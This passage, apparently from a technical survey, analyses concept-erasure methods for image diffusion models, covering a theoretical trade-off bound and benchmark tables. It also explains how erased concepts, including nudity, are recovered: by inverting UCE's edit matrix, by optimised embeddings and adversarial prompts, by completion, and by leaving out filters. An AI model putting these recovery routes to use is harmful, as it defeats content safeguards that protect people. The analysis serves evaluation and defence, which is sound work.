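If activations were single numbers, with horses between 0 and 10 and donkeys between 6 and 16, $\kappa$ for horse would be 0.4. Real activations have too many dimensions to compute the volumes, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. They count how many horse activations are as close to some neighbour's activation as two typical horse activations are to each other. The estimates were 0.81 for horse, 0.89 for dog and 0.27 for castle.

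Their theorem combines two requirements. The erased model is $\varepsilon$-robust if it meets the worst-case criterion for all prompts. It achieves $\gamma$-preservation if

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim N}\,\lVert\Phi(y)-\Phi_0(y)\rVert<\gamma ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the erased model's activation and $N$ picks one of the other concepts at random, then a prompt for it. According to the theorem, a model can have both properties only if

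$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

In this formula, $L$ is a smoothness constant, not leakage. It limits how much the probability of drawing the concept can change when the activation moves by one unit.

With equal $L$ and $\varepsilon$, the bound for horse is three times the bound for castle. Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174, so for $\varepsilon=0.05$ an eraser would have to move the activations of other concepts by at least 4.4 on average to remove horses, and by 1.5 to remove castles. At $\varepsilon=0$ the bound is $\kappa/L$, so perfect erasure with no change at all is impossible whenever $\kappa$ is above zero. (Read literally, the strict inequality in the definition rules out $\gamma=0$ even for an unedited model, so the statement only has content if "$<$" means "$\le$".)

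### The proof

The argument has three steps:

1. Take a prompt whose activation lies in the horse region. The original model drew a horse for it, with probability 1, and the erased model does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By smoothness, the activation must have moved by at least $\Delta=(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of the widened horse region. Assume that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts land in this overlap, and that the edit moves their activations by at least $\Delta$ too.
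3. The average movement over all prompts for other concepts is then at least $\kappa\Delta$, which is the bound.

The weakest part of the proof is the assumption about prompts in step 2, which Wang and colleagues state in their appendix and call mass-volume regularity. They say it holds if each concept's activations are spread roughly evenly over its region, but that is not enough. Suppose the earlier example, with horses between 0 and 10 and donkeys between 6 and 16, also includes 98 concepts far from both. Even if donkey activations are spread perfectly evenly, only 40% of donkey prompts fall in the overlap, and donkey is one of 99 other concepts. The overlap therefore receives about 0.4% of the other concepts' prompts, and the true floor is about a hundredth of the stated one. The proof works if $\kappa$ is replaced by $q$, the actual share of other concepts' prompts that land in the overlap.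 Strict impossibility then requires $q > 0$, which does not follow from $\kappa > 0$.

Their measurements are consistent with this. After STEREO had erased horse, the activations for pony, donkey and deer moved by about 9.0 on average, and those for castle and car by 2.1. If the seven neighbours of horse moved by 9.0 and the other 57 concepts in the test vocabulary by 2.1, the average would be 2.9. The model still drew horses for 7.5% of indirect prompts, and with $\varepsilon=0.075$ the theorem requires an average of at least 4.3. Either some prompts produce horses far more than 7.5% of the time, or the step from volume to prompts fails.

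Step 2 also stretches the minimum displacement from the horse region to the wider region around it, by an appeal to continuity. Continuity alone does not keep the movement as large as $\Delta$. Smoothness gives a weaker result. A donkey prompt within distance $r$ of a horse activation must itself have drawn horses with probability at least $1-Lr$, so its activation has to move by at least

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}-r .$$

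This repair shows that the theorem is about prompts in the overlap that used to produce horses, such as "a horse and a donkey in a field". Any eraser must change the outputs for these prompts, but that hardly counts as damage to the model's ability to generate donkeys.

Step 1 has a smaller gap. A prompt belongs to the horse region if a picture sampled from it shows a horse, and the probability of that can be well below 1. If it was originally 30%, the activation has to move by only $(0.3-\varepsilon)/L$.

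### Smoothness and the choice of layer

The paper assumes the minimum displacement separately, but step 1 derives it from smoothness, so the proof depends mainly on smoothness. Wang and colleagues tested smoothness by changing prompts in four ways, from swapping in a synonym to naming an unrelated concept, and comparing the change in activation with the change in how often the picture showed the original concept. No pair of prompts exceeded a slope of 0.174. Because the constant $L$ describes those same pairs, the experiment measures $L$ more than it tests the assumption. All the pairs also come from the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the unedited model with the erased one.

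The value of $\kappa$ depends on the denoising step and the layer. For castle, it is 0.27 at step 25 but 0.77 at step 10. Horse has 0.80 at step 10, and the bound there is nearly the same for both concepts. Across six layers, the value for castle ranges from 0.00 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of concepts, which is much more stable than the values.

The ratio of three does appear in a later layer, where STEREO moved the activations of horse's neighbours by 233.4 on average and those of castle's neighbours by 75.9, a ratio of 3.1. For the other four methods measured, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6. These results fit a lower bound, but the four animals have similar values of $\kappa$ and moved by similar amounts under STEREO, so the agreement rests on a comparison between animals and one building.

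### A filter moves no activations

An output filter that discards every picture of a horse lowers the probability of a horse from 1 to 0 without changing any activations. The smoothness inequality then becomes $1\le L\cdot 0$, so the assumption fails and the bound does not apply. The same holds for an edit to the decoder, or for one that acts only after the denoising step at which Wang and colleagues measure activations. They say that the theorem covers any mechanism that displaces activations as assumed, but none of these does.

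If the clause compares pictures, a limit exists that needs no assumptions about the network. Let $h(y)$ be the probability that the original model draws a horse for prompt $y$. An erased model that draws one with probability at most $\varepsilon$ must differ from the original, in total variation distance, by at least

$$h(y)-\varepsilon .$$

For $\varepsilon=0$ and any prompt with $h(y)<1$, a filter with an ideal detector reaches this limit exactly, because it removes the pictures of horses and keeps the proportions among all other pictures. If a donkey prompt never produced a horse, its outputs need not change. Perfect removal and perfect preservation of neighbours are therefore compatible in terms of the pictures produced. The difficulty is in building an accurate detector, since one that mistakes donkeys for horses will also remove pictures of donkeys.

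The bound is also uninformative about a retrained model. Training from scratch starts with different random weights, so there is no reason to expect a channel to represent the same thing in both networks. Activations would differ greatly even for "teapot", much as they do after a swap of channels. The retrained model would fail $\gamma$-preservation for any small $\gamma$ even though it drew donkeys well, and its large displacement would satisfy the inequality whether or not learning about horses had helped it with donkeys. The activation measure makes more sense for fine-tuning, which starts from the original weights and usually stays near them.

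### Thirteen methods

Existing methods may still face a trade-off in practice, regardless of the theorem. Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier assigned each picture one of 65 labels. Indirect prompts left out the concept's name and used words that often accompany it in captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for horse. Preservation is the classifier's accuracy on the edited model's pictures of other concepts, as a share of its accuracy on the original model's pictures. The table shows results for seven of the methods, averaged over the five erased concepts.

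| Method | Concept absent, direct prompts | Concept present, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| Safe latent diffusion | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
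| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

(The paper's summary gives STEREO 99.8% in the first column, but its five separate results average 98.5%.)

No method combined more than 90% removal on direct prompts with more than 80% preservation of neighbours. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% removal and 76.4% preservation. The methods mostly damaged neighbours, and all except STEREO kept preservation of unrelated concepts above 85%.

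In this test, safe latent diffusion and RECE both leaked less than STEREO on indirect prompts and preserved about three times as much. STEREO therefore does not mark one end of a trade-off between leakage and preservation, although it appears to when compared with SEOT, which edits the prompt's embedding during generation. The leakage figures are averages over ordinary prompts, so they cannot establish the theorem's $\varepsilon$.

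### A labrador is a dog

STEREO's preservation falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises, from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog, which is the most striking evidence for the role of overlap. But the fall may have another explanation, because Wang and colleagues chose neighbours by closeness in activation space, and many of those neighbours are examples of the target itself.

| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbours that are examples of the target | STEREO, neighbours preserved |
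|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | at most 1 of 6 (keep) | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 (kitten) | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 (pony, mare, stallion, foal) | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 (all but koala) | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever) | 1.8% |

A perfect eraser of dogs would preserve none of dog's five neighbours, because the $\varepsilon$-robust definition requires removing everything an ideal detector counts as a dog, including labradors. STEREO's result for dog is therefore close to perfect under the erasure half of the framework and very poor under the preservation half. The share of neighbours that belong to the target rises in the same order as $\kappa$, so preservation would fall from castle to dog even if erasure did no harm to any other animal. The overlap has the same problem, since mares alone account for 0.78 of horse's 0.81,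 while donkeys alone would give 0.41.

The results for five additional targets are inconclusive. Snake has a $\kappa$ of only 0.37, and Wang and colleagues list it among the concepts that can be erased cleanly, because ESD removed "snake" from 97.9% of pictures and preserved 81.3% of the neighbours. But all seven neighbours are snakes, including cobras and pythons, so the erasure failed under the ideal-detector definition.

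Some of STEREO's damage to neighbouring concepts is real. Only one of cat's neighbours is a cat, so a precise eraser could have kept 80% of them, but STEREO kept 27.6%. The results for castle also show that better preservation is possible. AdvUnlearn removed castles from every picture made with a direct prompt and kept 83.1% of the neighbours, while SEOT removed castles from 98.0% of those pictures and kept 98.2% of the neighbours.

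There is less evidence from newer models. On SDXL, ESD preserved 90.9% of neighbours for cat, 85.0% for castle ($\kappa$ = 0.72) and 77.1% for dog, again in order of $\kappa$, but three concepts and one method are too few to separate the effect of overlap from that of the choice of neighbours. On FLUX, whose layers mix text and image differently, the estimate of $\kappa$ was near 1 even for airplane and teapot, so nobody can yet test the scaling there. ESD still preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbours on FLUX, compared with 95% or more of unrelated concepts. The figure for castle was 40.5%, so subtypes are unlikely to explain all of the loss.

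### Tigers after cats

Other experiments distinguish the target from its neighbours more carefully. In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) count "kitten" and "tabby" as part of "cat" and use animals such as tigers and cheetahs as the neighbours. For artists, the neighbours of Van Gogh include Cézanne. The figures show how often a classifier recognised the concept named in the prompt.

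| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

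For artists, the trade-off was very consistent. The more thoroughly a method removed the target, the fewer similar artists the model could still imitate. For objects, stronger erasure seems to have done no further harm to neighbours past a certain point. UCE removed little and left neighbouring objects almost unharmed. The other four methods all scored about 65% on neighbouring objects, even though the model still drew the target three times as often after ESD as after Receler.

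Dog breeds are another clean test because each breed is a distinct concept. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that UCE, MACE and RECE all removed the bluetick hound completely, but accuracy on other breeds fell to 57%, 46% and 73% of the original. The paper's own method, which restores the features that neighbours share with the target, removed the bluetick and kept 76% of the accuracy on other breeds. When it removed alpine sea holly, it kept 82% of the accuracy on other flowers. Designing a method to preserve neighbours can therefore reduce the damage, but this one still lost about a quarter of the accuracy on other breeds.

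Erasing a concept also does less damage to concepts that are further from it. Saha and colleagues found that accuracy on concepts outside the erased set fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, with the largest losses among those closest to the target. *SELECT* reports the same pattern, so almost any method will appear to preserve other concepts well when results are averaged over a broad list.

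### Green bananas and brown dogs

A model may still draw every object on the list but fail to combine them correctly. When Saha and colleagues asked a model for a blue couch and a potted plant after "couch" had been erased, it drew the plant blue. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested for this kind of damage systematically by removing nudity and then using unrelated prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The composition score in the table averages results for eight skills, including colour, counting and spatial layout. FID is a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, and lower is better.

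| Method | Nudity absent | Change in composition score | Two requested objects both drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | 35% | 17.9 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | 34% | 18.3 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | 27% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −11% | 24% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −17% | 24% | 18.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −37% | 20% | 18.5 |
| EDiff | 100% | −84% | 0.3% | 73.1 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removal and composition. Several methods show this trade-off, but ACE, which edits cross-attention, removed nudity almost completely with no average loss in composition, and a variant of ResAlign reached 100% removal with a loss of 3%. The removal figures come from a fixed set of 200 prompts and involve no attack, so they do not show that these results would hold under attack.

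AdvUnlearn's FID barely moved, and its accuracy on single objects was 93%, the same as the original model's, but it lost more than a third of its ability to follow a compound prompt. The model would still have satisfied a preservation clause that listed only FID and single-object accuracy.

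## Which erasure methods could meet which definition

When an erasure method fails a test, we can't tell from the result whether better training would have fixed the problem. We can find the best a method could achieve by assuming that its optimisation succeeds completely and working out what the resulting model would generate.

### Closed-form edits

UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), changes only the matrices that turn a prompt's embedding into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. Let $c$ be the concept's embedding, $c^*$ the embedding of its destination (often an empty prompt), $c_j$ the embeddings to preserve and $W_0$ one of the original matrices. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the objective as

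$$\min_W\ \lVert Wc-W_0c^*\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2 .$$

It has an exact solution, $W=W_0M$, with

$$M=\Big(c^*c^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2I\Big)\Big(cc^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Developers therefore reach the optimum in a single calculation. At the optimum, the concept's name has nearly the same effect as its destination. This could satisfy a definition under which prompts with that name should produce the destination's images.

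The same formula rules out the worst-case criterion over all embeddings. $M$ does not depend on $W_0$, so it is the same in every layer, and editing the weights is equivalent to keeping the original weights and multiplying each vector of the prompt's embedding by $M$. $M$ is invertible for all but at most 768 values of $\lambda_2$ (768 is the length of each vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4). A user who multiplies the embedding by $M^{-1}$ therefore gets exactly the original model's response, for any prompt.

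Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with $c=(1,0)$, $c^*=(0,1)$, $\lambda_2=0.1$ and nothing else to preserve. The edited model responds to $c$ as the original model did to about $(0.09,\,0.91)$, which is mostly the destination $c^*$ but keeps 9% of $c$. If the user enters $(11,-10)$ instead, the $c$ component grows to 1 and the $c^*$ component cancels, so the edited model responds as the original did to $c$. The remaining $c$ component disappears only when $\lambda_2=0$, and the formula then requires the erased and preserved embeddings to span all 768 dimensions.

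Gong and colleagues derived an embedding that restores a concept after UCE, and for a single edit their formula reduces to $M^{-1}c$. When they entered the embedding for nudity, the edited model generated nude images again. Their own method, RECE, maps a shrunken version of this embedding to a harmless concept and repeats the process. For nudity, it does this three times, which takes about three seconds in total. The shrinking is necessary because erasing the full embedding badly damaged unrelated images. But each round still multiplies embeddings by one matrix, which will almost always have an inverse, so RECE makes a restoring embedding harder to find but does not eliminate it.

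RECE does help with ordinary prompts. In 4,703 images generated from the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts (feet and armpits included) for the original model, 186 for UCE and 66 for RECE. Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on data filtered for nudity, had 485. A method that perfectly matched a model trained on filtered data could therefore do much worse on this count than RECE.

### Fine-tuning against a named prompt

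Concept ablation trains the model to denoise images given the concept's prompt $c$ the way the original model does given an anchor prompt $a$. At the optimum, $p(x\mid c)=p_0(x\mid a)$, where $p_0$ is the original model's distribution, so the concept appears for $c$ as often as it originally did for $a$.

ESD pushes further. It trains the prediction for the concept's prompt towards

$$\epsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(z_t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing)\big],$$

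where $\eta$ is the strength of the push. If this succeeds and predictions for the empty prompt stay unchanged, guidance multiplies the push by $\omega$, and the finished images roughly follow

$$p(x\mid c)\ \propto\ p_0(x\mid c)^{-\omega\eta}\,p_0(x\mid\varnothing)^{1+\omega\eta}.$$

This is the tilt away from the prompt described earlier, with $\beta=1+\omega\eta$. Suppose dogs appear in 90% of images for "dog" and 1% of unprompted images. Concept ablation with an empty anchor would leave 1%, while ESD with $\omega\eta=1$ would leave about 0.001%. (The formula is approximate because adding up noise predictions at each step does not sample exactly from the tilted distribution.)

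For the prompts they train on, both methods could satisfy a definition based on a target distribution. Neither can guarantee anything about all embeddings, because a network could reach zero loss by changing only its response to the training prompts. Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) call this concealment in *Unlearning or Concealment?*. They used the original model for the first quarter of the denoising steps and an erased model for the rest. Van Gogh's style returned in a model erased with a version of ESD, and dragons in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski returned after concept ablation. Nudity did not return in a model erased with SDD, which trains the model's predictions for the concept to match its unprompted predictions.

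Some newer objectives do not determine what the model should draw. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) penalises the concept's representation only if it stays too similar to the old one or keeps less than 40% of its former similarity to an anchor. Many sets of weights avoid both penalties, and they may produce different images.

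### Lowering the likelihood

Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the noise badly on images of the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, measures how the weights changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. If either method made images of the concept improbable enough for every prompt, the model could meet the worst-case criterion over embeddings with a small positive $\varepsilon$, provided the initial noise is random.

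Neither gradient ascent nor task vectors guarantee this. Prediction error has no maximum, so gradient ascent has no optimum and the developer has to choose when to stop. The error is also only an upper bound on $-\log p(x\mid y)$, up to constants, so the images could in principle stay likely while the error rises. With task vectors, the developer chooses how far to move the weights, and no objective connects that distance to a limit on leakage.

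The methods do not specify a replacement either, although they tend to produce one. When Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of erasure, models edited by gradient ascent or task vectors often produced a consistent alternative, while ESD produced more varied images. Cho and colleagues' retrained models also produced consistent wrong outputs, but nobody has shown that edited and retrained models produce the same replacements.

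### Training against an attacker

STEREO, AdvUnlearn and Receler search for inputs that bring the concept back and train the model to resist them. In an idealised form, they solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in U}\ \Pr_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid u)}\big(D(x)=1\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $U$ for the inputs the attacker may use. If the search always found the worst input and training then brought its leakage below $\varepsilon$, the model would meet the worst-case criterion on $U$. No other kind of weight edit discussed here aims so directly at that criterion.

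However, the guarantee would not extend beyond $U$. *VisualErase* (2026) points out that RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO are designed to resist attacks through prompts or embeddings, but not through the initial noise or half-finished images. The search used in practice is also far weaker than the ideal one, because it follows gradients from a few starting points and can miss the worst embedding.

### Changing the generation procedure

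Safe latent diffusion steers every image away from a description of unsafe content. If the steering were exact, it would tilt the distribution against images that this description makes more likely, even when the prompt never mentions the concept. But like any tilt of fixed strength, it can fail on prompts that make the concept very likely. Strengthening the tilt lowers image quality, which *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* attributes to a single broad direction that also suppresses harmless features.

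In Moon (2025), *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, safe latent diffusion cut the share of unsafe images from 65% to 34%, about as much as ESD did. Under attack, the share was 50% for safe latent diffusion, 48% for ESD, 54% for concept ablation and 78% for UCE, compared with 80% for the original model. Steering during generation was therefore no weaker than several weight edits against an attacker limited to prompts.

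An output filter can do better. The resampling filter described earlier reaches the tilted distribution exactly, although the detector's misses can dominate its output. If the filter returns a blank image instead of drawing again, the chance that a user receives the concept is at most the detector's miss rate. This limit holds for every input only if the miss rate also holds for every input, and an attacker will look for horses that the detector fails to recognise. A blank image also serves users poorly when they asked for a donkey and the model happened to add a horse.

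None of this protects released weights, since their owner can leave out the extra code.

### Seven edited models and thirteen concepts

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The ESD-x version of ESD changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the denoising network's other layers instead. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under different tests. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts that should have survived. The final version of the paper added classifier guidance, but its main results are the same as the preprint's.

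| Method | Named prompt | Adversarial prompt | Optimised embedding | Extra noise | Classifier guidance and noise | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.6% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 73.3% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | – | 36.9% | 70.4% |
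| Task vectors | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 35.1% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 20.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |

Each test can refute a different claim:

- **Adversarial prompts** can refute a limit on every prompt. RECE did well here, with 7.2%.
- **Optimised embeddings** can refute a limit on every embedding. RECE's 58.2% is what the algebra above would lead one to expect, since its edits can block many strings while leaving other embeddings that work.
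- **Extra noise** after each denoising step can refute a claim that the concept stays absent whatever the sampler. It cannot refute a definition that fixes the sampler.
- **Classifier guidance** pushes each half-finished image towards the concept, using a small classifier trained to recognise it. It can refute a claim that covers users who steer generation this way.
- **Completion** has the erased model finish an image that the original started, so it can refute a limit that covers images handed over at that step.
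- **Inpainting**, not in the table, has the erased model fill in the masked centre of a picture of the concept. It can refute a claim that the model won't restore the concept from its surroundings.

None of these tests can confirm that a method meets a definition covering every input. In one example, the noise test recovered a church after optimised embeddings and adversarial prompts had both failed to do so.

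The noise test also shows that leakage depends heavily on the sampler. The concept almost never appeared with the usual deterministic sampler, but standard samplers that add fresh noise brought it back in 13% to 21% of images for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, without any attack. The full test also tried several noise levels and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept. For UCE, this raised the rate only from 18.3% to 21.9%, so changing the sampler accounted for most of the recovery. A developer who promises a leakage rate should say which sampler it applies to.

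Lu and colleagues conclude that most methods avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closer to destroying it. The results for UCE and ESD-x strongly support the first claim. Gradient ascent resisted nearly every attempt to recover the concept, but the resulting model also drew unrelated concepts much less reliably, and a generally damaged model will produce fewer churches even if it hasn't lost that concept in particular. Greater resistance did not always come with greater damage. Task vectors withstood optimised embeddings as well as STEREO did, and scored 60.4% on unrelated concepts, compared with 52.8% for STEREO.

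Like completion, some of the other tests may supply the concept themselves. For example, the classifier that steers generation has learned what a church looks like. The clearest case is inpainting, where the classifier used for scoring judged the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. It reported the concept in 62% to 69% of images for every method, and might have done so even if a model had filled the gap with plain grey. CLIP scores for the masked area alone are more useful, and they fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

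*SuMa* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that some embeddings optimised on a model with a person's identity erased produced that person there but not in the original model. Nguyen suspects that the search rebuilt the face from related knowledge. That may be right, but the observation does not establish it, because an embedding can behave differently in the two models without anything being rebuilt. After UCE, for example, the embedding $M^{-1}c$ recovers the old concept exactly in the edited model but does something different in the original. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the concept would help to show whether the search rebuilds the concept or finds what erasure left behind.

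### Newer architectures

Most evaluations of trained erasure still use models with a U-Net, the type of denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026). The results may not hold for models with other architectures. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that older methods only partly remove concepts from FLUX, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net and relies on a different text encoder, T5. The proof that UCE is reversible may not apply to FLUX either, because it requires every edited layer to receive the same embedding, and in FLUX the text vectors change from layer to layer as they mix with the image.

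Kumar and colleagues propose BLOCK for FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity, which generates images as a sequence of tokens instead of by diffusion. BLOCK replaces a layer between the text encoder and the image generator with a network that imitates it using many separate features, only a few of which are active at once, and then redirects the features associated with the concept. On FLUX, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more often than the methods they compared it with.

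BLOCK's replacement layer is part of the model, but the image generator behind it keeps its old weights. The owner of a copy could therefore put the original layer back, since the original models are public, or pass the generator the vector that the original layer used to produce. The paper's claim that the change is impossible to remove, even for someone with the weights, is too strong. BLOCK is harder to switch off than a separate filter, but it is still avoidance.

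*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes a method that edits the neurons that respond most to a concept. On five diffusion and related models, the method removed six concepts at average rates between 74.6% and 96.8%, depending on the model. On the model with the lowest rate, about a quarter of attempts failed before any attack. Van Gogh's style came back after light fine-tuning. These studies suggest that newer models are at least as hard to erase from, but nobody seems to have run the full set of Lu and colleagues' tests on them.

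### Methods against definitions

In the table below, "ruled out by design" means that a method would fail even at its optimum, or has no objective that could lead to the definition. "Refuted by experiment" means that a tested model failed, and "not refuted" means that no test described so far has produced a failure. "Met" means that success follows from how the method works. The limit for embeddings is 10%, with random initial noise. The rates from Lu and colleagues are averages over thirteen concepts, so a single concept could exceed the limit even where the average does not. In the last column, the model may be trained on a few hundred pictures or for a few hundred steps.

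The table omits statistical bounds near a concept, which depend more on the individual model than on the kind of method. It also omits preservation, so a favourable mark for gradient ascent or STEREO does not reflect the damage to unrelated concepts reported above.

| Method | Matches the retrained model | Reaches a stated distribution for the named prompt | At most 10% leakage on every embedding | Resists recovery by further training |
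|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edits (UCE, RECE) | Refuted by experiment: UCE had a FADE score of 138, and two retrained models differ by less than 2 | Refuted by experiment: UCE drew named objects in 18.5% of images, far more than its destination should | Ruled out by design: an inverse matrix restores the original responses | Refuted by experiment: objects returned in 58% of UCE's images |
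| Named-prompt training (ESD, concept ablation) | Refuted by experiment: FADE scores of 152 or more on styles | Refuted by experiment: ESD drew named objects in 26.5% of images | Refuted by experiment: 65.9% for ESD-x | Refuted by experiment: objects returned in 77% of ESD's images |
| Likelihood reduction (gradient ascent, task vectors) | Refuted by experiment: only 52% to 60% accuracy on unrelated concepts, which retraining should preserve | Ruled out by design: no target distribution | Gradient ascent not refuted: 6.5% at most. Task vectors refuted by experiment: 10.3% | Not refuted: apparently untested |
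| Adversarial training (STEREO, Receler) | Refuted by experiment: 53% accuracy on unrelated concepts for STEREO | Not refuted: STEREO removed the concept, but nobody has compared the full distribution | STEREO not refuted: 6.3% at most. Receler refuted by experiment: 56% | Refuted by experiment: nudity returned in 61% of Receler's images |
| Guidance during generation (safe latent diffusion) | Ruled out by design: the weights still reflect the concept's images | Not refuted: nobody has compared its images with an exact tilt | Refuted by experiment: 85.5% on explicit prompts | Ruled out by design: the user can omit the guidance |
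| Output filter | Ruled out by design: the weights still reflect the concept's images | Met: redrawing samples exactly from the target that its score defines | Not refuted: a blocking filter passes if its detector misses at most 10% on every input | Ruled out by design: the user can omit the filter |
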